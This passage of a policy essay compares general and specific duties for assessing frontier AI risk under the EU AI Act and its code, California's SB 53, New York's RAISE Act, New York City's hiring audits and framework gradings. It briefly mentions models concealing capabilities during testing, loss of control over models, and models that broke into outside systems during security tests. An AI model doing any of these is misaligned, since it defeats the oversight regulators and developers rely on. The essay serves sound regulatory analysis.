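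Assumption D, that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, has gained support. ARI reports that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments over the past two years. ARI campaigns for binding rules, so its assessment isn't neutral, and its outline doesn't describe the individual cases. If the assessment is broadly right, it favours closer control. Schuett and colleagues note that bad incentives could count against either approach, since an unwilling company might interpret a principle too generously or look for loopholes in a rule. But a regulator can see a loophole in the text of a rule and close it.

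Assumption E is that regulators lack expertise and information. In 2025 the drafters of the EU code called for a large expansion of the AI Office, which supervises these companies for the European Commission, to 100 staff in its safety unit and 200 working on the Act as a whole. They also worried that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier. Regulators without expertise and information will find it harder to write good rules, but they will also find it harder to supervise a general duty, and supervision is the more demanding task day to day.

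The argument therefore depends heavily on assumption F, that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. Schuett and colleagues consider judging "significantly easier", and point out that regulators can ask independent experts for help. Workplace regulators have often found the opposite. Washington State rarely used its general duty on ergonomics, and British inspectors rely on detailed guidance, so someone still had to write the details. A regulator may easily see that a safety plan is poor but struggle to prove it against a company's lawyers. AI regulators do have one advantage, because they can study 15 companies far more closely than a labour inspectorate can study thousands of workplaces.

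In June 2026, according to ARI, the Trump administration effectively restricted the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. A government can evidently intervene against a particular model without a detailed rule, but these events don't show whether it judged the risk correctly. ARI describes the outcome as a de facto licensing scheme and wants a clearly defined procedure for such decisions.

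Finally, assumption G is that frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty. They are few and rich, so this is plausible as long as the law covers only them. If the EU's compute threshold covered the makers of hundreds of models, many smaller companies would have to guess what "acceptable" means. Uncertainty can also benefit a large company, which can afford to defend a convenient interpretation for years.

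Together, the assumptions make a good case against prescribing safeguards and detailed test procedures too early. They make a weaker case against naming the hazards, requiring particular information, or setting a threshold where a reliable indicator exists.

### Who decides what is acceptable?

Critics' main objection to general duties is that the company judges its own conduct. It chooses the tests, decides what result would be worrying and concludes that the remaining risk is acceptable, while it stands to earn a great deal from releasing the model. ARI would let developers advise on safety standards but give the government the final authority. Schuett and colleagues would answer that close oversight prevents companies from judging themselves. But the oversight has to exist first, and ARI says there is not yet an independent market for checking AI companies' safety claims. It would have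 the government check them until one develops.

General duties are also harder to enforce than specific ones, particularly when an official who wants to stop a release has to rely on information the company supplied. The usual reply is that easily enforced duties can be trivial. Many of California's heat citations, for example, were for poor training or record-keeping. This is a fair objection to rules about paperwork, but it applies less to rules about results.

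A general duty can also hide disagreement about how much risk is acceptable. Suppose one company accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that its model helps someone carry out a mass-casualty attack, and another accepts only 1 in 100,000. Both could truthfully report that they have reduced the risk to a level they consider acceptable. The public would not learn that the two levels differ a hundredfold, and legislators who disagree just as much could all vote for the same wording.

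Nobody can yet estimate such probabilities well, so writing one into law could give a false impression of precision. A legislature could instead set a threshold on something measurable, as the British noise regulations do for sudden loud peaks. It could also require each company to state the level it has chosen and explain why. Either approach would make the disagreement public. It would also give opponents something specific to oppose, as Washington's ergonomics rule did.

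ARI's own outline shows how difficult it is to be more specific. It calls for a "rules-based" framework and describes principles as necessary but insufficient, yet it also relies on general terms. It would require "adequate" safeguards for models with dangerous capabilities and allow the government to stop a release that poses "substantial" risks to public safety. ARI has promised a detailed proposal, but the outline mainly changes who interprets these terms, giving the final say to the government instead of the company. That is an important change, and a legislature could make it without knowing which numerical thresholds are right.

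### What both kinds of duty can miss

General and specific duties to assess risk share some limits. Kaminski, in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), argues that treating AI's harms as risks to manage is a political choice. Her article covers AI in general, including systems that help choose job applicants or decide who gets medical care, but much of it applies to frontier models.

She points out that risk regulation usually assumes people will use a technology and tries to fix its faults, when it might sometimes be better not to use it. A duty to assess and reduce risk tends to steer a company towards adding safeguards until it can release the model. Legislators can counter this by making prohibition a real possibility. Exceeding the limit on workplace noise can lead to an order to stop work, and ARI wants a procedure for prohibiting or pausing the release of a model.

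Risk regulation also works best on harms that people can count. Kaminski warns that it can overlook other harms and the people who suffer them, who often belong to marginalised groups. A specific duty makes this worse if companies look only at the named indicators. A general duty covers every harm in principle, but the European experience showed that it doesn't guarantee attention to the less obvious ones. The risk of overlooking harms is still a good reason to keep a general duty alongside any specific ones.

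Kaminski's concern that risk regulation can disguise policy decisions as technical ones qualifies the case for thresholds. A figure in a regulation looks scientific, but someone has decided how many people may be harmed and how much to spend on preventing it, as with limits on noise at work. A general duty involves the same decision, but it is even harder to see because an employee of the company may have made it in private.

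Finally, neither kind of duty normally compensates the people who are hurt. Courts can compensate them through liability claims, and lawmakers can learn from those claims where safety measures have failed. Kaminski notes that the lighter forms of risk regulation now common for AI lack this feedback. A detailed rule could weaken the feedback if a company could defeat a claim by proving it had passed every required test. ARI would prevent this by stating in the law that compliance gives no immunity from liability and creates no presumption against it.

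## What do frontier AI laws now require developers to assess?

The EU, California and New York now have laws on frontier AI, and all three let the developer decide how much risk is too much. EU law requires developers to test their models and to assess and reduce systemic risk, and a voluntary code describes how to do so. California and New York mainly require developers to write and publish an account of how they manage the worst risks, and to report certain incidents.

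### The duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires companies that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk to do four things:

- "perform model evaluation" with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave
- "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level"
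- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office
- give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity.

The duty to assess and mitigate is about as general as regulation 3 of the British workplace regulations. It lists no hazards, prescribes no method for estimating risk, and sets no level above which risk is too high. The Act's definition of systemic risk barely narrows the duty, because it includes harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and "society as a whole".

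The duty to evaluate is more specific because it prescribes a type of measurement. A developer who released a model without testing it would clearly breach this duty, but Article 55 doesn't specify which testing protocols to use. A harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, could eventually do so. Until the EU publishes one, developers may rely on a code of practice to show they comply.

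### Naming and estimating the risks

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's code covers all five steps of a risk assessment. It is quite specific about the first. Every developer who signs the code must consider four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents**, for example if a model makes it much easier for people to build such weapons.
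- **Loss of control**, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence**, meaning large and sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation** of large populations or of people who make important decisions.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as major accidents or damage to democratic processes, and write scenarios for how each could happen. The code therefore combines a short list of specific risks with a general duty, much as British workplace law does. Because loss of control is on the list, developers must assess it even if they consider it far-fetched.

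To estimate each risk, the developer first gathers information that doesn't depend on the model, such as incident records, expert interviews and forecasts (Measure 3.1). Then it tests the model with methods that are at least state of the art (Measure 3.2). It can choose from several methods, including question sets, simulated attacks and human uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a task with the model than with other available tools. Some of the testing must be open-ended, to look for behavior that nobody thought to test for.

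These tests produce indicators, such as a score. Measure 3.3 requires the developer to work out how the capability could lead to harm. For a biological weapon, someone might ask the model for advice, grow a pathogen and release it, and the developer would have to judge how much the advice helps at each stage. Measure 3.4 then requires the developer to estimate how likely and how severe the harm is.

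Such estimates are still very uncertain, and the code accepts them in words or numbers. Its examples include a score such as "moderate", a likelihood and an impact such as "unlikely" and "high", and a range of probabilities in per cent with a range of damage in euros. So one developer could report a moderate risk of a major cyberattack while another reported a 1 to 2 per cent chance of damage between €1 billion and €5 billion, and a regulator couldn't tell which risk was larger.

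Measure 3.5 of the code requires developers to keep monitoring a model after release, for instance through user feedback and reports of misuse. They must normally also give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and they usually can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. These evaluators are the code's nearest equivalent to an inspector who repeats a doubtful noise measurement, but the developer sets the criteria for choosing them.

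### How good the tests must be

An appendix to the code sets three requirements for model evaluations. The result must be accurate for the test itself (internal validity), which requires large enough samples, repeated runs and test questions that were not in the training data. It must be a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test (external validity). Other people must be able to get consistent results using the same data, code and conditions (reproducibility).

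These requirements are sensible, and a regulator could use them to reject a careless test, but they leave a lot to judgement. The appendix sets no minimum sample size or maximum margin of error, so the evaluator decides what counts as "large enough".

It treats elicitation in a similar way. Developers must try at least as hard to bring out a model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it would, and must minimise the risk that the model conceals what it can do. Schuett and colleagues had recommended a duty of this kind. The figures the appendix does give mostly concern time and staff. For example, it considers 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations and counts three years of relevant work as one suitable qualification for an evaluator.

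Developers must also have outside evaluators test the model, with two exceptions. One is for developers who fail to find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call that stays open for 20 business days. They can go ahead without one, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The model must score no higher than the reference model on benchmarks of general abilities and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from negligible or immaterial differences. There must also be no other reason to expect a materially higher risk. This is one of the few places where the code prescribes a comparison between measurements.

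The reference level is less demanding than it sounds, because a model can serve as a reference if it was on the market before the Commission published the chapter in 2025, the developer knows enough about it, and the developer has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A noise law like this would presume that a new machine was acceptable if it was no louder than one already on sale. The reference level can also rise over time, because any model that completes the code's full assessment can become a reference for later models.

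### Who sets the acceptable level

Measure 4.1 of the code requires developers to define "systemic risk tiers", which are levels of capability that call for stronger safeguards. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. Tiers are compulsory for the four named risks, but developers may use different criteria for other risks if tiers are unsuitable.

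The developer chooses where each tier begins. Suppose two developers test their models on the same 100 simulated cyberattacks, and one starts its top tier at 50 successes while the other starts it at 80. A model that succeeds in 65 would need the strongest safeguards at the first company but not at the second. Both companies could satisfy Measure 4.1 if they justified their figures.

Requiring a measurable tier is still better than requiring only that developers keep risk acceptable. The AI Office can compare the tiers of different companies and ask why one is so much higher. It can also check whether a model has reached a tier that its developer said would require more protection. But a measurable tier need not be a number. "Can break into well-defended systems without human help" would probably qualify, and a developer could affect the result by choosing which systems the model is tested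 against.

Developers must also forecast when their models will pass the highest tier reached so far, and leave a safety margin for errors such as weak elicitation. Under Measure 4.2, they may proceed only if the risks are acceptable, a judgment they make themselves. If the risks are not acceptable, they must add safeguards and assess the model again, and where necessary hold back, restrict or withdraw it.

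### Safeguards and their effects

The code lets developers choose their safeguards against misuse and misbehaviour, but requires the safeguards to be "sufficiently robust" against attempts to get around them. It suggests several, such as training the model to refuse certain requests and limiting access to vetted users.

The code is most specific about cybersecurity and incident reporting, which other industries have dealt with for years. Developers should protect their models against a group of about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an attack. The listed measures include multi-factor authentication and checking at least every six months who has access to an unreleased model, but developers may use other measures that achieve the same objective. The code also sets firm deadlines for reporting serious incidents: two days after the developer learns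 of the model's role in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

Developers also have to test whether their safeguards work, including against jailbreaks. Before release, they must send the AI Office a report that compares the risk with safeguards to the risk from the fully elicited model. This comes close to a duty to measure an intervention effect. However, the code sets no minimum effect and allows risk estimates in words, so a developer might comply by reporting that its safeguards lowered a risk from "high" to "moderate".

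The same report must include all evaluation results that help to explain the risks, and must describe how the developer ran and scored each test. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation, which lets regulators check some of the answers behind a score. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

### What the Commission can enforce

Companies can decline to sign the code, but they must then show the Commission that they comply with Article 55 in some other adequate way. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) states that following the code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. HSE's guidance on workplace risks has a similar status.

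The code may nevertheless influence how officials read the law. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told journalists in November 2026 that the AI Act requires companies to use external experts to test very capable models, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Article 55 doesn't mention external experts, but the code does. If the courts agreed with her, companies that never signed the code would have to meet that part of it too.

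The duties in Article 55 began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission can now demand information, obtain access to a model to test it, and require a company to reduce a risk. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", and says most of the relevant companies have signed the code.

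Under the EU AI Act's *Article 101*, a company that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The same limit applies if a company refuses to let the Commission test its model or supplies misleading information. When the Commission sets a fine, it must take into account the company's commitments under the code.

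These powers matter because most of the evidence comes from the developers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three campaign groups and several researchers and politicians complained that the most demanding obligations depend on companies' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about test results and computing.

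### California and New York

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed the stricter SB 1047. An analysis for the California Assembly called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency to make developers safe and accountable. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists the law's four main requirements. Developers must publish a framework for managing risk, publish a report before releasing a new frontier model, send risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents.

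The California Legislature's *SB 53* imposes only an indirect duty to assess risk. It requires a large developer to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework, so the developer must carry out any tests the framework includes, and has less to do if the framework is undemanding. The developer must also send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models.

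SB 53 is more precise about the harm it is meant to prevent. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control. These figures define how severe the outcome must be, but they do not specify how likely it must be before a developer has to act, or what capability makes a model dangerous. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that the law aims to make developers more transparent about how they define and assess their own thresholds.

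New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to establish and publish safety protocols, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. The amendment brought the law closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Both states now apply their fuller requirements to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

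The amendment also cut New York's maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, according to Morrison Foerster. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million, and each later one up to $3 million. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. Bad publicity or a lawsuit could cost a large developer much more than the penalty, but only if someone notices that its published account is inadequate.

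The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also state, in almost the same words, that collective safety depends partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. This sentence is in each law's statement of legislative intent, which comes before the duties. If it were itself a duty, it would be a general one, similar to the one in British workplace law.

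At the federal level, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord in September 2026 that covers internal controls and outside auditors. The politics may be changing, since Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Concerns about AI and data centres contributed to the win, according to voter surveys cited in a *Financial Times* report that Uuk summarises.

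The table compares the binding laws with the EU code.

| | EU AI Act, Article 55 | EU code | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main verbs | Evaluate, assess, mitigate, report | Identify, analyse, determine, mitigate, report | Write, implement, publish, transmit, report | Establish, publish, report |
| Named risks | None beyond the definition of systemic risk | Weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence, manipulation | Catastrophic risk, with three kinds of incident | Catastrophic risk |
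| Who sets the risk threshold | Left open | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Numbers fixed in the text | 10^25 operations (in Article 51), for coverage | Reporting deadlines and some security details | 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue, for coverage; 50 casualties or $1 billion, for severity | 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue, for coverage |
| Must developers show what safeguards achieve? | Not expressly | Yes, but with no minimum effect | They describe their approach | They describe their approach |
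| Who checks | AI Office | AI Office and, with exceptions, outside evaluators | State emergency office receives reports; attorney general enforces | Attorney general enforces |
| Maximum penalty | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None of its own | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

### The compute threshold

Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

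A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations for every parameter (one of the numbers that the model learns) and every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training data would therefore need:

6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^25 operations

That is just over the threshold. A developer can do this calculation before training starts, when there is no model to test, which helps regulators who want early warning. Companies must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models.

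But the result indicates very little about how dangerous a particular model is. It would stay the same if the developer replaced every text about dangerous viruses in the training data with the same amount of poetry, or added strong safeguards. A similar rule for factories would apply noise law wherever the machines exceed a certain horsepower. Powerful machines are often loud, so the rule would pick out many noisy factories, but someone would still have to measure the noise.

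Legislators expected the threshold to become outdated. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act calls it an "initial threshold", which the EU should adjust as technology changes and supplement with capability tests. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when necessary. In 2025, the code's drafters expected the threshold to cover hundreds of models before long. They suggested that the Commission could raise it, base it partly on capabilities, or give companies a quick way to contest the presumption. The original figure was still in force on 27 July 2026.

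A dangerous model can fall below the threshold because it needed little computing to train. The Commission can still designate it as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold. The California Legislature acknowledged the same gap, noting that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risks and require another law.

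The American threshold of 10^26 operations is ten times the EU's. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that, based on estimated compute, the models of France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere fall below the American threshold. A model between the two thresholds can have a full set of duties in the EU and none under SB 53.

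### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Most governments have to deal with models that companies build abroad. Schwab and colleagues examined the EU and 19 other jurisdictions in this position, including Brazil, Kenya and Canada. They searched laws, official guidance, strategies and proposals for provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibited uses or capabilities, and serious incident reporting.

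Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22 per cent of all the provisions were in binding law. Three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models. Several governments have set up bodies that can test models, but almost none of these bodies has the power to act on the results.

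The researchers counted provisions, so a sentence in a strategy paper has the same weight as an enforceable duty to test. The 22 per cent figure is therefore a rough guide to how strict these governments are. The finding about evaluation duties is more informative because it concerns a definite legal obligation, and the researchers also recorded where they had confirmed that a provision was absent.

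Prohibitions in these jurisdictions were nearly four times as likely to concern how people use an AI system as what the system can do. A ban on using AI for fraud, for example, applies only once somebody attempts fraud, so it gives a developer no reason to measure how good a new model is at fraud before releasing it.

Incident reporting has gaps too, including in places that do have frontier developers. A comparison of SB 53 with the EU AI Act by Gomez and colleagues, cited by Schwab and colleagues, found no duty to report near misses and no way to combine related incidents that are individually too small to report. If catastrophes are rare, near misses may be the best available evidence of how likely catastrophes are. The EU code partly fills this gap, since a report on a serious incident should include any connected pattern of near misses that the developer has detected.

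Countries without their own evaluation duties might still benefit from the EU's. Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing views on this. One is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and supply the full safety documents only in Europe. The other is that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that making a different version for each market would cost too much. The second view seems more convincing for safeguards built into the model, but it doesn't extend to test results. The code requires developers to send their full reports only to the AI Office, so other governments may see only a published summary.

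## How have general and specific AI duties worked so far?

The laws on frontier AI are too new for anyone to have measured their effects, but two laws on other kinds of AI have a longer record. New York City prescribes an exact measurement for hiring software, while the EU requires large online platforms to assess "systemic risks" but lets them choose the method. For frontier AI, the most useful evidence so far comes from researchers who have graded developers' published safety frameworks.

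### New York City's hiring audits

Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It applies to automated employment decision tools, such as software that ranks job applicants. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor test it every year for bias by race and sex. The employer must publish the results and tell applicants about the tool.

The auditor has to calculate an impact ratio, which *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) defines as a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool advances 200 of 500 men (40 per cent) and 90 of 300 women (30 per cent), the impact ratio for women is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. Anyone with the four counts can check it.

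Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and calls for a closer look, so the tool in the example would attract attention. But Local Law 144 prescribes an indicator without a threshold, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking that law. The city hoped that applicants would avoid biased employers and that publicity would push employers and software vendors towards fairer tools.

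The indicator is also less precise than its formula makes it look. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules do not specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process. If a tool advances 50 per cent of men and 45 per cent of women, its impact ratio is 0.9. If recruiters then hire 10 per cent of the men who applied and 6 per cent of the women, the ratio for the whole process is 0.6.

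Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, because ratios from so few people are unreliable. The exclusion is statistically reasonable, but it removed about a fifth of the ratios in the first audits that researchers collected, most of them for indigenous groups.

### 18 audits among 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023 as job seekers would, spending up to half an hour on each. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Only 14 of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City had a report. The sample consisted mainly of companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so the rate may be different for employers such as warehouses or restaurants.

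The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool, some may have put the report where nobody could find it, and others may have decided that the law did not apply to them. The researchers call this situation "null compliance", in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell which of the rest broke the law.

The main reason is how the city defined the tools. Software is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that gives the software's score a weight of 50 per cent, and the interview and the CV 25 per cent each, needs an audit. An employer that uses the same software but gives the score and the interview 50 per cent each doesn't, because the score doesn't outweigh the interview. Applicants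 have no way to check these weights, and a busy recruiter may follow the score whatever the official weighting. According to SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, lawmakers originally meant to cover most such tools and narrowed the scope late in the drafting.

When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of them said the law did not apply. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City, to comply with the law. The law evidently changed how that company hired, but nobody has to audit human recruiters, so it is unknown whether they treated applicants more fairly than the tools would have.

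Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that employers published were below 0.8, but employers had considerable control over which results became public. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fall below 0.8. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The researchers also know of an employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two demographic groups.

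An employer with a bad result has a financial reason not to publish it. The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so one violation lasting a year would cost at most $547,500. A discrimination case can cost far more, and a published ratio of 0.7 would help the other side. The nine low ratios are therefore a poor guide to how many hiring tools are biased, even if each published tool was measured accurately, because the worst ones may be missing.

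More audits appeared later. By early November 2024, Gerchick et al. (2025) could find 44 reports covering 116 audits. The public would probably not have had this information without the law. But without knowing how many employers the law covers, nobody can tell whether 44 reports is most of what the city should have received or a small fraction.

### Enforcement by complaint

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly in response to complaints. Complaints are a weak basis for enforcement because applicants rarely know whether software affected their rejection, or how much. *Null Compliance* reported no known complaints as of its publication.

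In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller criticised how the department handled complaints and found its reviews of employers' compliance inaccurate. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department did little to look for breaches on its own initiative and reviewed the bias audits inadequately. The department has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

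Better enforcement would help with employers that are clearly covered and publish nothing. It would help less with those that say the software is only one factor among several, because an inspector would have to establish how recruiters actually use it. Heat inspectors in California don't have this problem, because an employer can't dispute that a field is outdoors.

Since January 2026, Illinois's human rights law has instead prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use AI for these decisions (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). The prohibition applies even if an employer chooses not to measure anything. But someone has to prove the discrimination, which is much easier with the kind of figures New York wanted employers to publish.

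### Risk assessments by online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act clearly defines which companies it covers but is vague about what they must measure. It covers online platforms and search engines that reach more than a set number of people, so a large platform can't avoid being covered by describing its software differently. Under Article 34, these companies must assess the systemic risks of their services every year. They must also reduce the risks they find and submit to independent audits.

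The Act lists four categories of systemic risk, including illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, and some factors that every assessment must consider. As *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) points out, it contains no single definition of the term. The categories and factors make the duty more specific than one to assess "risk" in general, but the Act doesn't prescribe an indicator for any category or a level at which a platform must act.

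Platforms have published their assessments, but these are hard to compare. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) covers the reports of eight platforms, released between August 2024 and January 2025. Regulators had given no guidance on the method, and each platform took its own approach, except that Facebook and Instagram, which both belong to Meta, shared one.

Suppose one platform reports that it removed 95 per cent of the illegal posts its users complained about, and another reports that 2 in every 10,000 views were of illegal content. Both figures could be correct, but a regulator couldn't tell from them which platform exposed people to more illegal material. The first figure also leaves out every illegal post that nobody complained about. If platforms can choose their own measures, they can easily exaggerate the effect of a safeguard, such as a new filter, by reporting the measure that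 improved most.

Some of these risks would be hard to quantify under any law. Whether a platform violated somebody's freedom of expression by deleting a post depends partly on whether it had a good enough reason. *Click, Branch, Audit* (Sekwenz, Winkler and Rebrean, 2026) proposes a decision tree for such cases. The assessor records which right is affected, how the platform justifies interfering with it, and how severe, widespread, lasting and reversible the effect is. An auditor who disagreed with the conclusion could then find the step where the reasoning went wrong. This is a sensible way to make a judgement checkable without presenting it as a measurement. The proposal came two years after the first of the eight platforms' reports, so a general duty may take a long time to acquire a common method if regulators don't supply one.

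The audits should make up for some of this vagueness. If an auditor finds deficiencies, the platform must correct them, document what it did and undergo another evaluation, according to *Doing Audits Right* (2025). This goes further than New York City's law, which doesn't require an employer to change anything after a bad impact ratio. But *Doing Audits Right* calls the auditing rules ambiguous in several respects. An auditor can easily confirm that a platform considered all four categories of risk, but has no official standard for how well the platform should have measured them.

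### Grading the developers' frameworks

Frontier developers also choose most of their own methods, and the EU code and California's SB 53 require them to describe these methods in a framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks of 12 companies. The researchers did the work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk.

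The researchers used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On each criterion, a framework scores between 0 per cent, if it doesn't mention the subject, and 100 per cent, if it is exemplary. The researchers weighted the criteria by importance and combined them into four equally weighted parts. Anthropic had the highest average, 34 per cent, after scoring 26 per cent for identifying risks, 21 for analysing them, 41 for treating them and 49 for governance. The median was 18 per cent, and the Canadian developer Cohere came last with 8.

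These scores measure written commitments, not safety. A company could be more or less careful than its framework suggests. The researchers checked whether a company had defined a threshold, but not whether the threshold was at a safe level. They disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. They published their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check the grading.

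The individual findings are more useful than the totals. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a rule that fewer than 1 per cent of jailbreak attempts may succeed. None defined its acceptable risk as a combination of severity and probability. OpenAI, for instance, counts thousands of deaths or grave injuries as severe harm, but doesn't state what chance of such harm it would accept. Most companies use phrases like "meaningful uplift" without quantifying them.

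OpenAI wrote a fairly exact threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research. It would be reached if a generation's worth of progress took one-fifth as long as it did in 2024, and this pace continued for several months. People could still disagree about what counts as a generation.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company copying the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. The room for improvement is greatest in governance, where the best commitments would score 75 per cent and the median is 20. For risk analysis, the best commitments would score only 39 per cent. The researchers suggest that companies haven't adopted good governance practices that already exist, whereas good methods of estimating AI risk may not exist yet. If so, legislators could set specific duties on matters such as audits and who can stop a release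 well before they could do so for risk estimates.

Independent checks are among the neglected practices. Seven of the 12 frameworks included no commitment to internal audits. Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A company could pass such a review with paperwork alone, as some employers do with their stress assessments.

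Nine of the twelve frameworks scored 0 per cent for looking for risks that nobody has identified yet, and the other three scored at most 10 per cent. Assessments can also happen too late. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into outside organisations' systems during security tests, and an assessment made just before release would come too late to cover such incidents.

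The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader and more recent. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The indicators cover a range of subjects, including frameworks, actual testing, whistleblower protection and harm that models are already causing. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades on the American scale from A to F.

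| Company | Framework score (Stelling and colleagues) | Framework grade (Future of Life Institute) | Overall grade (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34 per cent | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33 per cent | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21 per cent | C− | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20 per cent | C | C |
| xAI | 16 per cent | D | F |

Both assessments put Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but they disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues give Meta credit for explicit written commitments, such as detailed scenarios of how its models could cause a catastrophe, and mark Google DeepMind down for wording that leaves it free to decide later. Even this small disagreement shows why a regulator couldn't simply adopt one of these scores as a legal standard. The institute's grades are also harder to check, because it keeps the individual experts' grades confidential.

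The two assessments agree on the main weakness. The Future of Life Institute also finds that frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear statement of who makes decisions. It advises Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make theirs measurable.

The French company Mistral came last in the index, although it is based in the EU, which has the most demanding law. It had also failed to publish a framework that it promised at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. This counts only weakly against the EU's approach, because the evidence for the index ends two months before the Commission gained the power to enforce its rules on these models. The next edition should be a better test.

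### When developers change their own thresholds

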